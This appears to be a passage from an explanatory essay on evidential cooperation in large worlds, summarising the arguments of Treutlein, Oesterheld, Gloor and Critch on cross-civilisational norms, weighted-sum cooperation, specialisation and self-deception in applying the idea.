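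Treutlein also mentions an approach that does work, which is to start from a default that is in the core. Any deal that leaves nobody worse off than that default is then in the core too. The parties would still have to agree on which core outcome to start from, and he leaves that open.

Subgroups may also have a reason not to leave. Oesterheld warns that finding a clever way to exclude others from a compromise is evidence that others are excluding you in other ways. Player 1 may be in a strong position in this deal but in player 3's position in another. If agents like her leave whenever leaving benefits them, she should expect to be left out as well. This reason is weaker if she is more certain that her position is always strong.

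Gloor is less worried about leaving people out. Including more kinds of partner adds people who might help you, but each of them then has more kinds of partner to help, and everyone has more values to learn about. He thinks the gains come from shared priorities and specialisation, and that having more partners adds little by itself. He had already argued in CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 1* for cooperating mainly with value systems one knows well.

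### Producing what most strangers want

Critch thinks that instead of looking for individual partners, which is inefficient, a civilisation would do better to estimate what the whole population of civilisations values and produce that, because many of them would then reward it at once. Suppose civilisations of every kind get equal weight. An act worth 10 to each member of a kind that makes up 1% of the population adds an average of 0.1 per civilisation, while an act worth 1 to each of 60% of civilisations adds 0.6.

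He also thinks civilisations influence what the population as a whole values or tolerates, much as voters do. For example, they could agree on rules against harming outsiders or refuse to take part in certain kinds of trade. On this view, distant civilisations resemble members of a society with norms more than traders in a market.

Critch expects many of these norms to be familiar, and suggests that moral philosophers have long been working out something like them, very roughly. His main candidates concern respect for boundaries, such as a person's skin, a garden fence or a national border, which others should cross only with consent. A rule about asking before entering someone's home is easier to imagine elsewhere than a rule about following this season's fashions. Anyone who thinks about the first rule can see where the boundary is and that others would notice it too. Boundaries would therefore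 be focal points that don't depend on a shared language or history.

He doesn't claim that such norms enforce themselves. People often treat one another badly, and he strongly suspects that AI systems wouldn't automatically discover and obey the norms either.

One commenter asked why civilisations would end up with norms at all, when each could work out its own values and then merge its utility function with everyone else's. Such a merger is close to the common weighted sum. Critch replied that merging already requires norms, because the parties have to choose between adding utilities and multiplying gains, and deal with any party that exaggerates its preferences to get a larger share. They also have to check that no group would do better by merging against the rest, which is the problem of the core again. The commenter added that much of the population might consist of AI systems that other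 civilisations created by accident, whose values would be even harder to guess.

Another commenter doubted that human moral philosophy is a good guide to what strangers want, because it reflects the peculiarities of humans and life on Earth. Perhaps most civilisations hate logarithmic spirals for reasons unknown to humans, and people are breaking a widely shared norm without realising it. The same commenter found the idea about boundaries somewhat plausible but saw little convincing mathematics behind it. It is also unclear whom the norms would protect. Other civilisations might consider humans too primitive to count, or treat what people do to animals as a defection that justifies defecting in return.

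Critch's proposal is most convincing for norms that any group of separate agents would find useful. But those norms mostly forbid things, so a civilisation that respects every boundary still has to decide how much of its resources to spend on other people's goals, and which goals to choose.

### What advocates advise

Oesterheld argues that in practice ECL gives people reasons to promote ordinary cooperation, moral pluralism and moral reflection. He also wants people to ensure that their descendants practise ECL, since those descendants will be smarter and better able to work out how to benefit distant cooperators. He therefore thinks it is perhaps most important that future superintelligent AI systems reason correctly about decision theory.

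The weighted sum also gives people who follow ECL a reason to cooperate in ordinary situations. Suppose two people on Earth are in a prisoner's dilemma where each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. If their values are equally common among cooperators elsewhere, someone who follows ECL cares about the total, which is 4 if both cooperate, 3 if one does and 2 if neither does. A third person who follows ECL therefore has a reason to encourage each of them to cooperate, even with no stake in the outcome. In some other dilemmas, the total is lower when one person cooperates than when neither does, so persuading only one of them would make the outcome worse.

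A player who follows ECL would cooperate in a single round whatever the other player does. If they play repeatedly, she should still punish defection to some extent, because otherwise the other player has reason to keep defecting.

ECL also gives people a reason to hold back from promoting their own values at the expense of others'. Oesterheld compares a society's values to a rope that different groups pull in different directions. Suppose you care more about suffering than most people do, and your society's concern for it is about average. If you try to shift concern from nature or happiness to suffering, this is evidence that people elsewhere who care less than average about it are pulling the other way, and your efforts and theirs may cancel out. Oesterheld makes an exception for societies whose values are far from the average among cooperators, because everyone might gain from pulling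 those societies towards that average.

Moral reflection is a less certain recommendation. Many people favour it because they expect their own views to win, and they can't all be right. Oesterheld also notes that debate sometimes makes people's attitudes more extreme.

People with very different hopes for the future tend to agree more easily on what to avoid, such as war, suffering, premature death and extinction. Oesterheld therefore suggests that research on preventing the worst outcomes from AI could benefit a wider range of values than work toward one particular future. He thinks this is worth investigating but probably not a top priority, partly because concrete work has been hard to find.

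Small groups might do best to spread the idea of ECL itself. According to Oesterheld, someone who persuades two other people to cooperate doubles her impact compared with cooperating alone. This works only until she runs out of people willing to think about such speculative questions.

### Specialising without fooling yourself

Gloor's CLR post tries to turn the common weighted sum into something a person could use. Nobody can calculate the sum for every decision, so he looks for simple rules that approximate it. The easiest is to help other value systems when they benefit a lot and you lose little, and to avoid hurting them for small gains. He points out that this is good advice even for people who reject ECL. His longer proposal includes these steps:

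- Consider only value systems that exist on Earth, and weight them by the number and influence of their supporters who are seriously interested in ECL. Then adjust for accidents of history that made some of them unusually common here.
- Ask the supporters of each what they think would help most. For value systems you don't know well, use a random procedure to decide which ones to study.
- Change the resulting projects so that they harm other value systems less and help more of them.
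- Work mainly on whichever project you have the clearest advantage in, compared with other people interested in ECL.

The last step might require someone to spend her career on goals she doesn't share. Gloor thinks comparing oneself with other people on Earth is quite feasible, but hopeless with unknown agents in other universes. He expects specialisation to produce particularly large gains, but it is riskier than working on a shared priority, which still does some good by one's own standards if ECL doesn't work.

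His main worry is what he calls superrationalizing, which means following a different rule from the one you think you are following. He imagines two groups, the Straightforwardists, whose priorities most other cooperators share, and the Complicatedists, whose priorities are unusual and hard to understand. The Straightforwardists might tell themselves that a rough approach is good enough, support whatever is popular, and assume that everyone else will do the same. But they are satisfied with a rough approach because it favours them, and the Complicatedists don't have that reason.

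The Complicatedists can make the opposite mistake. They might work on popular projects out of duty, while trusting that somebody better placed will look after their unusual goals. If even they never check whether they are well placed to help a rare value system, they have little reason to think anyone else is checking.

Calling a project "good from an ECL perspective" can hide how unevenly the gains are shared. Each person may choose a project that increases the total, while the people whose goals are hardest to serve get nothing or even lose. For the deal to benefit those people, others have to look for the rare opportunities to help them, and take those opportunities.

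### Whether people know enough

Gloor called his practical suggestions highly speculative and wrote them partly as an exercise in what would follow from certain assumptions. He wasn't convinced that ECL has strong implications for what people should do. He thinks mistakes needn't ruin the plan if people honestly try to be impartial, because their errors should then be as likely to favour one value system as another. But that assumes they don't fool themselves in the ways he describes.

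Oesterheld thinks the study of biological and cultural evolution can give people at least weak evidence about distant cooperators' values. Weak evidence may be enough to show that most of them dislike suffering and war. It helps much less in deciding how many hospitals to give up for a beautiful building, and the gains from specialising depend on such trade-offs.

Ignorance also limits what an agent can expect in return. If Alice can only guess what distant strangers want, strangers who reason as she does can probably only guess what she wants. Suppose that if everyone knew what everyone else wanted, giving up 1 unit to help them would bring her 4 units of help from agents in the same position. If only one guess in five is right and wrong guesses help nobody, she can expect 0.8 units back, even with a perfect decision link.

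CLR's list of work on ECL includes 2023 entries on its implications, on whether people can benefit the values of distant AI systems, and on whether human choices are analogous to those of such systems. Even knowing well what others want would help little if agents were correlated mainly with those who share their values, as in DiGiovanni's model.

Treutlein lists how values are distributed among cooperators as an open problem. He asks whether humans can usefully make progress on it and, if they can't, whether superintelligent AI systems could. He says his model is meant to help develop the theory and isn't ready to be applied, though it could be used for preliminary simulations of how large the gains might be.
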